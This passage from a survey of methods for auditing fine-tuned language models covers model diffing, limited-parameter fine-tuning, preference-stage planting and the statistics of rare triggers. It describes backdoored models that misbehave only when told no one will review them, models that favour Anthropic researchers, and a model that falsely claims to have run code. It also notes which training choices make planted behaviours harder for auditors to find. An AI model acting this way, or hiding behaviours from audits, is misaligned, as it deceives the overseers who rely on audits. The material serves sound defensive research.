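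Truncation also depends on training having taught the model one main thing. On the model with 52 hidden biases from the earlier auditing game, keeping one direction revealed no biases, and keeping two or three revealed three biases in ten guesses. The AuditBench models were also trained with low-rank adapters, which limit how many directions can change. The post leaves open whether the method works when training updates all the weights, as preference tuning at AI companies often does.

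The workshop paper's other method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the difference between the fine-tuned model's logits and those of a reference model, much as Goodfire did. It matched the results of truncation. It also worked without the original model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference. This would help outside auditors who have only the finished model.

### Reading both models' answers

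Comparing weights or logits is unnecessary if the models' answers reveal the difference. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested this with 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences between two models' answers to each prompt. A program then grouped similar differences, and the language model summarized each group as a claim such as "Model A gives shorter answers". The competing method ran the answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers.

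The researchers checked the claims on 500 new prompts, measuring how often a claim applied and, when it did, how often it pointed to the right model. The two methods scored about the same on both measures, but the language model's claims were more abstract. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's claim was that one used tables to organize information, while the feature-based method's claim was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw those tables.

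Both methods found the planted behaviour in a model trained to give risky financial advice. The claim that the model gave harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of prompts, but was correct for all of them. Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The model never stated this assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts, few of which gave it any reason to, so a method that relies on those answers could not have found it.

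Google DeepMind got similarly mixed results with agents that write their own prompts to compare two models. When the change was subtle, these agents did better than agents that examined a single model. On a model with a secret behaviour, they found real differences but not the intended one, which the researchers attributed to how the model had been built.

### Bringing a behaviour out with a little training

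Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a model by training it further. They reasoned that a model which already has a behaviour in some contexts should need less training to show it everywhere than a model that has to learn it from nothing. They fine-tuned each model on blatant examples of a behaviour while updating only a random fraction $p$ of the parameters in a low-rank adapter, and scored the result as

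$$R = \frac{e(M_{t,p})}{e(M_{t,1})}$$

where $e$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after $t$ steps, and $M_{t,1}$ is the same model trained with the whole adapter. A value near 1 means that the restricted training brought out nearly as much of the behaviour as unrestricted training. With too few parameters no model learns anything, and with too many every model learns the behaviour, so the useful range was mostly 3% to 25% of the adapter.

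The first tests used five small models that misbehaved only if the system prompt included a statement that nobody would review their answers. Ten standard attacks, such as supplying the start of an answer, failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls, but limited-parameter fine-tuning on 450 examples without the trigger succeeded.

The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. These models had been trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, the combination that Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found hardest to audit. However, Kane and colleagues had chosen the seven that showed their behaviour most clearly. The examples only had to be related to the behaviour. For the model trained to express scepticism of AI regulation, they were answers that dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment.

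Two further tests involved behaviours nobody had planted. An earlier search of many prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. Training 5% of the adapter gave an $R$ of 0.64 for this behaviour. $R$ was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

An auditor can therefore test for a behaviour without knowing its trigger, but must already suspect the behaviour and write examples of it. The method doesn't recover the trigger, and the researchers did not measure its false-alarm rate or compare it with other audit methods in a realistic setting.

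### Behaviours planted in the preference stage

Most model organisms learn their behaviour in a separate fine-tune at the end of training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes audits unrealistically easy. They planted three harmless behaviours in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each behaviour appeared about equally often whichever method was used.

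For the most realistic version, the researchers altered part of the preference data that OLMo 2's developers had used and repeated the DPO stage, so the behaviour was one small part of ordinary preference tuning. These models were usually among the hardest to interpret. Activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right behaviour being identified in 10.8% of cases, compared with an average of 41.1% across all the trained versions. Steering with activation differences also worked less well on these models. The Italian food behaviour was an exception, because reading words from the activation differences worked comparatively well.

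This is the closest test so far of the problem an auditor of preference tuning faces, and the result is discouraging. It also fits the earlier finding that the Activation Difference Lens did not find a clear trace of chat training. But the models were very small, and the ranking of the other training methods changed from one behaviour to the next. The study did not include Diff Mining, which counts the tokens whose logits rise most and might detect fainter changes.

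Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a behaviour. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to read in two, made it easier in two, and had little effect in four. Passing the behaviour on to another model hid it better. When a different model learned from a DPO-trained model's answers, the oracles succeeded only 5.6% of the time.

### A trigger in one prompt out of 10,000

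Suppose a planted behaviour appears in response to one prompt in 10,000 and changes five tokens of a 300-token answer. The share of all token positions that it changes is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{5}{300} \approx 0.0000017$$

or fewer than two positions per million. To find even one case, the auditor has to use a prompt that triggers it. The chance of at least one case in $n$ random prompts is $1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$, which reaches 95% at

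$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 30{,}000$$

This assumes that a triggering prompt always produces the behaviour. If it does so only one time in five, the auditor needs about 150,000 prompts.

A planted behaviour could realistically appear in only one in 10,000 answers. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, collected answers from 14 AuditBench models to a set of general chat prompts. The planted behaviour appeared in over 80% of answers from the model that flatters users, but in only about 0.01% from the model that is positive towards Anthropic researchers. A rate that low still matters after release because, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models answer billions a day. At a billion queries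 a day, a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers would appear 100,000 times daily.

Knowing that the change covers only five tokens doesn't reduce the 30,000 prompts needed, because it helps the auditor decide where to look within an answer but not which prompt to use. A good guess about the topic helps far more. If the trigger appears in one of every 100 prompts on a topic, about 300 prompts on that topic are enough. A word list from Diff Mining could supply the topic.

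In one AuditBench case, a tool revealed the trigger for the hidden behaviour, which was favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely discovered this favouritism through chat, and none of the tools that read activations helped. Another tool had the target model write the user's messages, and it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, probably because such users appeared in the target's training data. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one, both with SFT concealment.

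Amplification can also shorten the search if the behaviour occasionally appears without its trigger. A hundredfold gain like the one in Goodfire's backdoor experiment would reduce the number of prompts needed from 30,000 to about 300.

Jones and colleagues instead forecast rare behaviour from a small test. For each query they estimated $p$, the probability that an answer shows the behaviour, and studied the queries with the highest values. They found that $-\log p$ for the riskiest query tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 100,000, the forecast is about one in 15,000 for 10,000 queries and one in 3,000 for 100,000. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous misuse were within a factor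 of ten of the actual risk.

Such a forecast requires a known behaviour and a risk that rises gradually from one query to the next. The second condition fails if the behaviour almost never appears without a secret phrase and almost always appears with it, because the 900 test queries then contain no trend to extrapolate.

When searching for a hidden behaviour before release is impractical, a developer can monitor for it while the model is in use. The auditor then doesn't need to find the trigger, because a user who knows it will supply it. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* checks whether activations line up with the main directions of the weight change as the model runs, and reports near-perfect detection of backdoor use.

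### What token sparsity adds to an audit

If tuning changed only a few tokens, an auditor who has a prompt that triggers the hidden behaviour can compare the tuned model with the original and get a short list of places to inspect. If harmless differences affect another 5% of positions in a 300-token answer, the list has about 20 entries. This saves little time on one answer, since a person can read 300 tokens in about a minute. The list is more useful when there are thousands of answers, or when the changed words look normal. A reader might miss a "yes" in place of a "no" in a fluent answer, but the comparison would mark it.

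Comparing probabilities can also reveal a behaviour that hasn't appeared in any answer yet. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) took 4,923 prompts to which a Qwen model had given no unsafe answer in five attempts each, and found that the model did give one for 16% of them when sampled many more times. In the earlier example, the probability of a harmful opening rises from 0.01% to 1%. An auditor would need about 300 answers to the right prompt for a 95% chance of seeing that opening, but a single comparison of the two models would show the hundredfold rise. The KL divergence at that position would be only about 0.04 nats, so the auditor would have to look for tokens whose probability had multiplied, not for positions with high divergence.

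Averaging over all positions hides such a change almost completely. Suppose each of the five tokens in the rare-trigger example has a divergence of 5 nats, which is very large. Together they add about 0.000008 nats to the average. Harmless style changes that affect 5% of positions by 2 nats each would add 0.1 nats, about 12,000 times as much.

Looking at individual positions avoids the averaging but produces a very long list of shifted positions. The 30,000 answers contain 9 million positions. About 15 of them would belong to the planted behaviour, and about 450,000 would be harmless shifts, many of them stylistic words like those Lin and colleagues found. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested a method that picks out the tokens where two models disagree most by KL divergence, and the disagreements it found were mainly about formatting.

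An auditor can shorten the list by discarding changes that recur across many prompts, such as a new preference for bold text. If this removed 99% of the harmless changes, 4,500 would remain alongside the 15 that matter. A language model could review that many passages, but it would have to recognize the important ones from a few words of context.

Frequent behaviours are easier to find, but then the token comparison may be unnecessary. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked their models for unintended behaviours, they found that the first KTO models often continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's reply. This happened because about 11% of the KTO training examples mistakenly had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The failure begins at one position, where the model should have ended its turn, so comparing the two models there would probably have exposed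 it. The researchers instead found it by having a language model read 11,060 of the agent's transcripts, a fifth of which contained the fault. They then corrected the data and retrained the models.

The choice of reference model also affects how crowded the list is. Comparing a finished assistant with its base model includes every change of tone and format from SFT onwards. Comparing it with the checkpoint just before preference tuning leaves out most of these changes, but it also misses any hidden behaviour already present at that checkpoint. Developers can make both comparisons because they keep the model from every stage. An outside auditor may have no earlier version. Szablewski and colleagues found that methods that examine a single model generally did worse than those that compare two.
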